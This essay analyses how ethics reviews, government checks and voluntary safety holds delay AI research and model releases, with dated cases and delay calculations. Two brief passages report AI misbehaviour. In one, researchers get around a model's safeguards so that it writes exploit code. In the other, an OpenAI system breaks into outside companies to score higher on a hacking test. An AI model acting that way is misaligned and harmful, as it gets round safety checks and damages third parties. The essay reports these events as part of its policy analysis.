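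According to NeurIPS, its 2021 ethics review ran during the period when authors respond to reviewers, so it didn't need a separate stage. Authors received the ethics reviews later than the others, which left them less time to reply. Most of the ethical problems weren't serious enough to prevent publication, and the conference's chairs decided the few cases that were.

*Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) warns that an extra review could delay feedback to authors and the final decision. It also describes a way to limit the delay, in which the conference accepts flagged papers on condition that they pass a later ethics review, so only those papers have to wait.

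A paper that a conference rejects on ethical grounds may wait months for the next conference. That delays publication, but the research is already finished. Which papers get an ethics review also depends largely on chance. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) describes an experiment in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers. One committee flagged 23 for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only three.

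If ethics flags slowed research, authors would presumably redo some of their work after a flag. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, tested this with papers that were rejected or withdrawn after ICLR flagged them. They found later public versions of 446 papers and compared the parts the reviewer had objected to with the original submissions.

| Change after the flag | Papers |
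|---|---|
| No visible change related to the concern | 217 |
| Mainly a change in wording or discussion | 153 |
| Changes to methods, procedures or both | 76 |

So 83% left the criticised work unchanged. The other 17% made changes such as adding safety tests, removing identifying details or restricting access to data. These changes would have taken some time, but the study didn't measure how much. Three authors agreed to interviews, and one described peer review as "really about an editorial process".

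The study may have missed larger effects on projects it couldn't trace. It started with 1,857 flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn, but about three-quarters dropped out of the comparison. Some authors may have abandoned their projects because of the flag, which would be the largest effect a review could have.

Nishi and colleagues propose an ethics check before authors can submit a full paper, while they can still change the data and experiments. This would probably make review more useful, but it would also add a required step early in the project, where a slow answer could hold up the research itself. A conference that tried it should record the dates of each check from the first day.

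### What a company board can delay

A company ethics board's effect on a launch depends on its powers and on when the company consults it. Suppose a product needs four more weeks of engineering, and an ethics review that starts today takes five.

| Board | Delay to the launch | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Can stop the launch | One week, plus time for any changes it orders | The launch has to wait for the review |
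| Can only advise | None, unless managers choose to wait | The company can launch without an answer |
| Consulted after the company has set the date | Usually none | Reviewers have to fit their work into the time left |

An ethics board may cause the longest delay when it reviews a product late and can still stop it, because engineers may have to rebuild finished work. If the same board reviewed the product at the design stage, the delay might be a week. The board would make the same decisions either way, so a company that complains about the delay should first check when it submitted the product.

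Google's external advisory council is a well-known example of a board that delayed nothing. It could only advise, and it never met. Google announced the council on 26 March 2019 and dissolved it nine days later, after employees protested against one of its members.

Internal boards at large companies have had more power. In September 2021, Reuters interviewed the AI ethics chiefs of Google, Microsoft and IBM about projects their companies had refused or restricted:

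- Google's cloud division turned down a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend to, after weeks of internal discussion. Google also blocked new features that analyse emotions.
- IBM refused a client's request for a facial-recognition system.
- Microsoft restricted software that imitates people's voices.

These cases show that some boards could reject projects, which critics of "ethics washing" sometimes overlook. They are poor evidence about delay, because a refusal ends a project. Its cost is the lost sale, weighed against any harm the product would have done. Only the lending project, on which Google spent weeks, gives any indication of time. The ethics chiefs also supplied the examples themselves, and would have had little reason to mention a harmless product that their board had delayed for six months.

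Interviews with ethics staff suggest that ethics reviews come under pressure from launch dates more often than they delay launches. For a study published in 2023, Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues interviewed technology workers responsible for AI ethics. The workers struggled to get ethics taken seriously in companies organised around product launches, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Product developers might describe the same reviews as a nuisance. A good survey would ask both groups about the same launches and check their answers against the recorded dates.

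### Meta automates its risk reviews

Meta's product teams used to need approval from staff reviewers before they could release updates to the billions of people who use Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook. The reviewers checked new features for risks to privacy, to children and from harmful content. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) cites internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments.

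Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself confirms that it has met the requirements before launch. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would audit them. The documents showed that it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety and risks to young people.

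Speed was clearly one of the aims, but Meta hasn't published how long the old reviews took, so the time saved is unknown.

Meta does measure how long other reviews take. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) describes a system that checks changes to Meta's software and approves low-risk ones automatically. It cut the median review time by 35%. The changes it reviewed caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes, though it was designed to select the safer ones. Code review looks for faults in software, not harm to society, so these figures are little evidence of how good an automated ethics review would be.

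Growing workloads help explain why a company would want to automate risk review. The number of code changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents. If risk reviews grew as fast, a team that had been using 80% of its capacity would need 121% of it, and its queue would keep growing unless Meta hired many more reviewers, reviewed fewer products or automated reviews.

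Meta laid off more than 100 risk employees in October 2025, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Michel Protti, the company's chief privacy officer, told employees that automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". Meta has not published audit results that would let outsiders check this. Last month, Harrison Dupré's *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) reported staff complaints about Meta's AI content moderation, but these concern the removal of users' posts, which is a separate process.

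Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that the company judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He also said that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Another former employee called the change almost self-defeating, because outside scrutiny of new products regularly finds problems that Meta should have taken more seriously. If so, Meta spends some of the time it saves before launch on repairs afterwards.

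Meta could test this with its own records. Its European headquarters in Ireland was to keep control of decisions about products and data in the European Union, so the company could compare launches there and elsewhere, before and after the change. It could compare launch dates and the number of features it later had to withdraw or fix.

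## How long safety testing and safety pauses have held back AI models

In the cases with published dates, safety work and government requests have delayed the release of finished AI models by two weeks to about seven months. The longest delays came while companies were building safeguards. Delays to training are more recent. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had paused training by July 2026, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a delay on 30 November.

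| Period | Model | Reason | Who decided | Length | What had to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 to March 2023 | GPT-4 | Safety testing and retraining | OpenAI | 195–225 days | Public release |
| July to August 2025 | OpenAI's open-weight model | Extra safety tests | OpenAI | 18–22 days | Public release |
| February to June 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos-class models | Weak protection against use in hacking | Anthropic | 101–128 days | General release |
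| 12 June to 1 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | A reported way round its safeguards | US government | 19 days | Access to a model already on sale |
| 26 June to 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Government concern about hacking | OpenAI, at the government's request | 13 days | General release |
| By July 2026 | OpenAI models in training | A security breach | OpenAI | Not published | Training |
| Autumn 2026 | New Anthropic frontier models | Weak misuse filters | Anthropic | Not published | General release |
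| Autumn 2026 | One Anthropic frontier model | More testing and monitoring | Anthropic | Not published | Full internal use |
| From November 2026 | Each new Anthropic frontier model | A brake on AI improving AI | Anthropic | 14 days | Use in research on later models |
| November 2026 to January 2027 | Anthropic's next generation | Security and alignment work | Anthropic | At least 42 days, still open | Start of training |

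A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time.

### Before 2026

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. It said it had spent six months making the model safer and better aligned, meaning more likely to behave as its developers intend. In its own tests, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for forbidden content and 40% more likely to give factual answers. OpenAI would have done some of this work anyway, because customers want accurate answers. Safety therefore added less than six months, but nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much less. Some people also used GPT-4 before its release through Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which opened to its first users on 7 February 2023.

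In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Some testers had less than a week with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. The testers spoke anonymously. The six months for GPT-4 included retraining, so the real cut was probably smaller than it sounds.

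The newspaper also reported that OpenAI often tested an earlier version of a model instead of the one it released. This keeps testing from delaying the release, because the tests can run while training continues, but testers may miss whatever the last weeks of training add.

OpenAI postponed its open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, twice in the summer of 2025. In June its chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the release to later in the summer, citing an unexpected research result rather than safety. On 11 July he postponed it again, from the following week, saying OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and couldn't withdraw the model once people had downloaded it. OpenAI released it on 5 August, about three weeks after the planned July release.

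OpenAI's researchers had also trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and reported that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. Some of that work may have started before July. OpenAI didn't publish a schedule, so the three-week estimate depends on Altman's statement that the model would otherwise have been ready.

### Mythos

Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, in February 2026. It initially shared them only with selected partners that defend software against hackers. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic made the models generally available only in June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed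 a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

The general release came on 9 June, so the wait lasted between 101 and 128 days, depending on the date in February. But a new model normally needs some weeks of further training and testing before anyone outside the company can use it. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) dates the launch of Mythos to April. If Anthropic could have released the model to everyone then, instead of only to partners, the safeguards delayed general release by between 40 and 69 days. That estimate may be too high, because a company also needs enough computing capacity to serve a large model to the public.

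The model that went on general sale in June differed from the one partners had used since April. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Claude Fable 5 with strong safeguards for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards for trusted partners. The dates therefore show how long the public waited for a model of this class, but not how long Anthropic held back any single model.

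In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Moving them in March might have shortened the wait. As with the ethics boards and the licensing office, staffing may have caused some of the delay.

The months of restricted access may have helped defenders, who could look for flaws in their own software before attackers had an equivalent tool. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had models of this class. A hold like this prevents harm only until someone else releases a similar model.

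### The suspension of Fable 5

Three days after the June release, the US government applied export controls to both new models, which meant Anthropic had to deny access to foreign nationals, even inside the United States. It couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Customers regained access to Fable 5 a day later.

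The government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same task to older and weaker models, including some of its competitors', and reported that they could find the same flaws and produce the same code. If that is right, the suspension prevented little harm. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and wanted its product back on sale, so the government's view of the evidence would be a useful check.

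Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic said the classifier stopped the Amazon method in over 99% of cases, and that government testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often, so the fix kept inconveniencing users after the 19 days ended, which a count of days doesn't show.

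Anthropic hasn't published how many of the 19 days went to studying the report, training the classifier and waiting for officials. The order covered only foreigners, so Anthropic might have avoided suspending American users if it had been able to verify nationality.

### GPT-5.6

On 26 June, two weeks after the export controls took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the government had asked for the limited release, and that OpenAI had already spent several weeks attacking and strengthening its own safeguards. OpenAI objected to this kind of government process becoming the norm but accepted it as the best route to a wide release. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) dates the general release to 9 July, which was 13 days after the preview began.

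For GPT-5.6, there is better evidence than in most cases of what would have happened without the government's request. Politico reported on 25 June that OpenAI hadn't planned to restrict the model until the White House asked, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*. If so, the request caused a delay of about 13 days. Fortune (2026) reported that officials had decided the model's abilities were similar to those that led to the restrictions on Anthropic.

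Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, ran additional tests, and that OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Word of the government's agreement came on Tuesday 7 July, and OpenAI launched the model on Thursday. The government's part therefore took about 11 days, and the two days before the launch look like ordinary preparation.

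Whether the government or OpenAI decided on the delay is disputed. A White House official denied that the administration had approved the release, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies choose their own timing. That is legally correct under the June order. But OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's products off the market, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than advice.

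### The June order and its framework

The executive order of 2 June 2026 gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as a "covered frontier model" before the 30 days of government access begin. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who get the model before the public does. The order sets no time limit for deciding whether a model is covered, and no limit on how long partners can have it before public release.

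The 30 days were a compromise. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft that Trump had been due to sign on 21 May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. BGR describes the 90-day window as voluntary, but The Next Web called it mandatory.

The effect of these limits depends on what the developer is doing in the meantime. Suppose its own final testing takes 21 days and the government gets access on the first day. A 90-day review would delay the next step by 69 days, a 30-day review would delay it by nine, and a 14-day review wouldn't delay it at all. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider allowing for up to 30 days in their release schedules. A developer that does so from the start can arrange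 other work around the review.

*US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that in May, before the order, the leading US companies agreed to submit models before release to a group that CAISI oversees, which would test them for risks in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. The administration didn't disclose the terms. In June it reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

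Officials finished the framework at the start of August, roughly on time. The threshold for a covered model is classified, but the framework isn't, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that observers had expected to see it. The White House then said it had no plans to publish it (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement. Smaller developers therefore have to plan releases around rules they may not have seen.

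In September the US government released 132 pages of records about its AI evaluation framework after the advocacy group Protect Democracy requested them and sued. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, stressed that the records revealed very little of the framework.

This secrecy makes claims about delay hard to test. BIS publishes an average for export licences, though an incomplete one, and environmental agencies publish the start and end dates of individual reviews. For AI models, the government could publish the dates on which it received access, gave its results and learned of the release, without disclosing the classified threshold. Thirty days is the maximum for one step. The average delay could be well below that, or above it if companies wait for a decision on coverage before the thirty days begin.

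### Anthropic's November measures

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive announced several measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), and called them first steps towards following rules he wants Congress to adopt. News reports conflated several of them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) opened by saying that Anthropic was pausing the release of its latest model and giving its researchers six more weeks to strengthen that model's safeguards. But the six weeks apply to a model Anthropic hasn't started training.

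*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next generation from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. No security incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei said it would continue if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

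Moving the start from November to January could mean a delay of 32 days (30 November to 1 January) to 91 days (1 November to 31 January). The delay can be exactly six weeks only if Anthropic had planned to start on 20 November or later. Six weeks is also a forecast, because the delay has not ended, and SpaceX's forecast of its own delay in 2024 was wrong by about six weeks.

**General release.** Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, because it had found they weren't good enough for more capable models. Amodei wrote in an essay that the pause had pushed back some launches, but he didn't name the models or say how long the delays were. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. If the pause began after that,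 it had lasted at most three weeks when the essay appeared. If it began earlier, Anthropic may have lifted it for those two models.

Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. An AI agent with access to company systems can do damage even before its public release. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that unreleased models were responsible for the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

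After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic waits 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei sees this as a first step towards limiting how fast AI systems improve their successors. The company calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait. Rojas notes that Amodei recommends legislation requiring more than 60 days, which is more than four times as long as Anthropic's current wait.

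Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, after moving dozens in earlier months. That could slow development even if no scheduled dates changed. But smaller-scale research continues during the pretraining delay, and Amodei expects it to "make up some (but far from all) of the delay".

OpenAI, like Anthropic, has paused model training. Altman said the Hugging Face breach, in which an OpenAI system broke into outside companies to score higher on a hacking test, forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Without a start date, an end date or a list of the affected training runs, we can't tell whether the pause delayed training by a weekend or a month.

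### Testing and repairs

Companies usually report the time spent testing a model and the time spent fixing what the tests find as one period. Among the holds with published lengths, only the three weeks for OpenAI's open-weight model and the 13 days for GPT-5.6 seem to have consisted mainly of testing. The longer holds included building or retraining something. Anthropic needed new safeguards for its Mythos-class models, and OpenAI retrained GPT-4 in response to what testers found.

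A large amount of automated testing doesn't necessarily take long. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single Nvidia A100, an older chip, for automated attacks against GPT-5.6's safeguards. Spread across 10,000 A100s, that work would take about 70 hours, or three days. Testing by human experts is harder to speed up. Some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities surfaced only after two months of testing, which is a reason for caution about very short tests.

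Cutting the government's access from 30 days to 14 would not speed up a release if the company needs two months to build a working classifier. Whether those two months count as delay caused by testing depends, as with an ethics board's questions, on whether the product needed the repair anyway. If it did, the test only moved the work earlier. If the company would have released the model without the repair, the test caused the delay but also kept a known flaw from reaching the public.

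Outside testers can also save time by starting early. Johnson reports that Anthropic now has evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They can examine a model while its developers are still working on it instead of waiting until it is finished.

### Government review and company choice

In 2026 the government's interventions held back public access for 32 days in total, 19 for Fable 5 and 13 for GPT-5.6. The two periods overlapped by five days but affected different companies. Anthropic's own decision on its Mythos-class models held back general release for at least 40 days on the most cautious estimate, and its decision on pretraining will add at least 42 days to a different stage.

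Companies therefore account for more of the recorded delay than the government does. Federal review accounts for few of the days, which is little basis for blaming it for slow AI releases. However, the government affected a company's whole customer base without notice, which is worse for customers than a delay they can plan for.

The division isn't entirely clean. Anthropic said on 30 June that it had worked closely with the government for ten weeks as officials developed their approach to the June order, so the talks began around 21 April. Part of the Mythos hold fell in that period. Anthropic may have expected the government to act if it released the model widely, and a hold meant to avoid that would be only partly voluntary.

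### Holds and release intervals

In the autumn of 2026, a delay of a few weeks was a large part of the time between releases. Anthropic released about one model a month, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Claude Haiku 5.5 in October and Fable 5.2 in November. The 13-day delay to GPT-5.6 was a little under half of a month, and the 19-day suspension of Fable 5 was nearly two-thirds.

But Haiku and Fable are models of different sizes, and the customer for one may have no use for the other. The gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 is a better comparison for the most capable models, at 153 days. The version numbers suggest that there was a 5.1 in between, so the real interval is probably shorter. Measured against 153 days, the holds look like this:

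| Anthropic's hold | Days | Share of 153 days |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before using a new model in research | 14 | 9% |
| Suspension of Fable 5 | 19 | 12% |
| Pretraining delay, at its minimum | 42 | 27% |
| Mythos-class models, counted from partner access | 40–69 | 26–45% |
| Mythos-class models, counted from February | 101–128 | 66–84% |

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If a few months means three, six weeks is nearly half that gap. The comparison suits the pretraining delay, which postpones the next model itself, much better than it suits the release holds, because a company can keep using an unreleased model in its development work.

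The June suspension evidently didn't stop Anthropic from releasing a model a month in the autumn, but those releases might have come sooner without it.

### What companies gain by reporting holds

Nearly all these dates and reasons come from the companies, which can benefit from publishing them. Amodei's essay acknowledges one benefit, which is that many recruits join Anthropic because of its responsible practices. He says he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and adds that customers and the press can respond in a similar way. Holding a model back also advertises it, since calling it too dangerous to sell implies that it is powerful.

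The timing may matter too. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after the largest initial public offering on record raised $81 billion. The essay appeared 11 days after trading began and asked Congress for mandatory testing and for limits on training. These would bind Anthropic's competitors as well, and a company that has already slowed down loses less from a law that makes everybody do so.

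The delays may still be real. Telling new shareholders that the next product will be late is unlikely to please them, and a listed company can face lawsuits over false statements. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, who said that both companies have far more powerful models they have struggled to make safe enough to release. These accounts independently support the claim that safety is holding back releases, although some of these people want their employers to slow down further.

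OpenAI had a reason to stress the government's role in the GPT-5.6 delay, because it wanted that process to end. The White House had a reason to deny approving anything, because its order rules out licensing. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company has since adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, but again gave no figure.

The list of published holds is also incomplete. A company has little reason to announce that testing delayed a launch by four days, so short holds are probably missing, which would raise the average. Some models may never go on sale, and leaving out those holds, which would be the longest, would lower it. Anthropic's outside evaluators could help measure the pretraining delay by confirming the original start date and whether the chips and data were ready that day. If they weren't, part of the six-week delay would have happened anyway.

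## How to estimate what a safety review would cost an AI developer

A 30-day safety check before release would make the public wait up to 30 days longer for each AI model, but it would hardly affect how fast a developer builds the next one. A rule that made the developer wait before using a new model to build its successor would slow development more, because the wait would recur in every cycle. If a developer builds a new model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would slow development by at most 13%, and probably by much less. How much that matters depends mainly on how far ahead of its rivals the developer is.

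### Why opponents want less review

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned in May that government checks before release could make innovation "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley", according to Forbes' *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (2026). IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, accepted the idea of review but wanted an answer within "a few days or a few weeks". He said review would hurt America's ability to win the AI race if it turned into "a bloated bureaucracy".

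The Trump administration has made the same complaint about other governments' rules. Its December 2025 order on AI policy called state regulation "cumbersome", according to TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* (2026). The administration had already revoked President Biden's AI order, which it said would paralyse the industry.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, went further in September. He told a San Francisco conference to "run as fast as you can," according to a Guardian report relayed by Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). He also doesn't want unsafe products on the market, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. Dina's *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (2026) points out that a few weeks earlier he had said AI companies should pace themselves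 if they felt out of control. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train on, so it gains from speed more than almost anyone.

The better argument behind these slogans is that AI models now help build their successors, so delaying one model can delay every later one. The American lead over China is only months long, and a small recurring slowdown could erase it. If a country with weaker safety rules then built the most powerful systems first, the delay would not have improved safety.

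Amodei accepts much of this, although he wants development to slow down. In his November essay he called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Delay can also lead to deaths. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI will cure most major diseases within a decade, as he expects, each month of delay means more deaths, as in the argument about slow clinical trials.

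### Why others want much longer holds

Amodei argues in his September essay that the extra time is worth more now than it used to be. He thought the pause that campaigners called for in 2023 made little sense, because the models were too weak to show how a dangerous one might behave. Today's models do show this, and he believes even an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

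More than 1,100 AI workers signed a letter asking the US government to help make it possible to slow AI development, according to headlines that The AI Daily Brief (2026) collected. They requested tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, but did not request an immediate slowdown.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, asks for much more. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he writes for, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the US lead over China allows. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research soon and negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China refused, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

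Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even Anthropic's safety standard "woefully inadequate". He also thinks the worry about China has a reasonable answer, which is that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take sensible precautions.

One can calculate how many days of delay a hold causes, but both camps could agree on that number and still disagree about whether to have a hold. Lifland thinks the possible harm is losing control of AI altogether, while Huang told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 is zero.

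### A check before release

Suppose a developer finishes models on days 0, 90, 180 and 270, and each must pass a 30-day check before public release. The developer then releases them on days 30, 120, 210 and 300. The check causes a release lag of 30 days but doesn't slow development, so models still come out 90 days apart and the lag doesn't grow.

The calculation assumes that the developer can use the finished model internally during the check, that the check finds nothing that needs repair, and that the developer would otherwise have released the model at once. If the last assumption is false, the lag is shorter. In the earlier example, a company that needed 21 days for its own final tests lost only nine days to a 30-day check.

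A 30-day delay makes little difference to the ability of the best model available to the public. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index, and the best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the delay would leave the best public model about 1.2 points behind where it would otherwise have been. That is about a seventh of the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI puts at about 8 points. The gap would be larger if frontier models are now improving faster than the long-run trend.

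Customers would mostly wait the same length of time, so the delay wouldn't put one at a disadvantage to another. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's guide, gives two exceptions. A company can fall behind if a competitor gets early access as a "trusted partner", or if it urgently needs something only the new model can do.

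A late release also delays revenue, so a developer that pays for its next training run out of sales could lose some development time that the calculation doesn't include.

### A wait in every cycle

Now suppose the developer may not use a new model in its research until d days after finishing it. If each model takes G days to build, and no useful work gets done during the wait, every cycle lasts G + d days. Compared with development without the hold,

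pace = G / (G + d)

If development stops for 14 days (d) after every 90 days of work (G), its pace is 90/104, or 0.865, of what it would be without the delays, so it is about 13% slower. Over a year, the developer completes 316 days of work and loses 49.

The right value of G is hard to choose, because developers publish release dates and not the dates when they start using a model themselves. Release dates give a range:

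- OpenAI released its o1 model on 17 December 2024 and o3 on 16 April 2025, according to Epoch AI, which makes 120 days.
- It released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, according to Epoch AI, and GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026. That is 210 days for four version numbers, or about 52 days each.
- Anthropic took 153 days to get from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, and this autumn it released some model or other about every 30 days.

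The table shows the slowdown for Anthropic's 14-day wait and for the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require.

| Days between models (G) | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 32% | 67% | 75% |
| 52 | 21% | 54% | 63% |
| 90 | 13% | 40% | 50% |
| 120 | 10% | 33% | 43% |
| 153 | 8% | 28% | 37% |

The top row is unrealistic for Anthropic's own rule, which covers only models that advance the frontier and so wouldn't apply to a small, cheap model like Haiku. But the row shows what would happen if AI sped up its own development so much that a real advance came every month. A fixed wait slows faster cycles more, so it acts as a speed limit.

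All these percentages are upper limits, because researchers don't stop work during the wait. They carry on with the previous model. Suppose the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one. Then 14 days with the old model produce as much as 14/s days with the new one, and the real loss per cycle is

d × (1 − 1/s)

If a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 14-day wait to use it delays research by 4.7 days and slows a 90-day cycle by 5%. If it makes research twice as fast, the delay is seven days and the slowdown is 7%. If it doesn't speed up research, the wait doesn't delay it.

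Lifland's group has a much more detailed model of AI progress, which gives smaller delays than the simple formula. In its median forecast, a 14-day wait for every new model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that the forecasts for the longer wait are very uncertain. They also make the generous assumption that the wait would start in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement.

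If full automation of AI research is a year away and G is 90, the simple formula gives a delay of 57 days for a 14-day wait, about four times Lifland's estimate of two weeks. The two methods would agree if each new model made research about a third faster than the last. That seems plausible, but the agreement depends on assuming that full automation is a year away, so it is only a rough check. I would treat the delays in the table as the worst case and about a quarter of each as a reasonable central guess.

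### A single pause

Anthropic's pretraining delay is a one-time shift. If the next generation starts 42 days late and everything after it keeps its usual pace, every later model is also 42 days late. A 14-day wait added to each 90-day cycle would take three cycles, or about ten months, to cause the same delay, even if researchers did nothing useful while they waited.

The 42 days are also an upper limit. Amodei expects smaller-scale research to recover some of them. In Lifland's model, dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only two to three days later, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because Amodei was describing the next model and Lifland was forecasting capabilities that may come several models later. Lifland concludes that the six-week delay matters less than the 14-day wait would if Anthropic kept it up.

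Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). This is weak evidence that the delay is cheap, because many things affect one morning's share price. For example, Anthropic also published its paper on encryption at about that time, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

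### Leads among American companies

The leading American developers are often only weeks apart. On Epoch AI's index, Google took first place on 31 March 2025 and lost it to OpenAI 16 days later. This summer OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 17 days after Anthropic released Fable 5, and US officials reportedly considered the two models similar in ability.

With leads that short, a company could lose first place in the market if it alone undergoes a 30-day check, whereas the same check on every company would leave their order unchanged. A company that slows down voluntarily therefore takes a larger commercial risk than one would expect from the number of days. Amodei argued in September that coordinated pacing would let developers take time for safety work without losing their commercial position.

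### The lead over China

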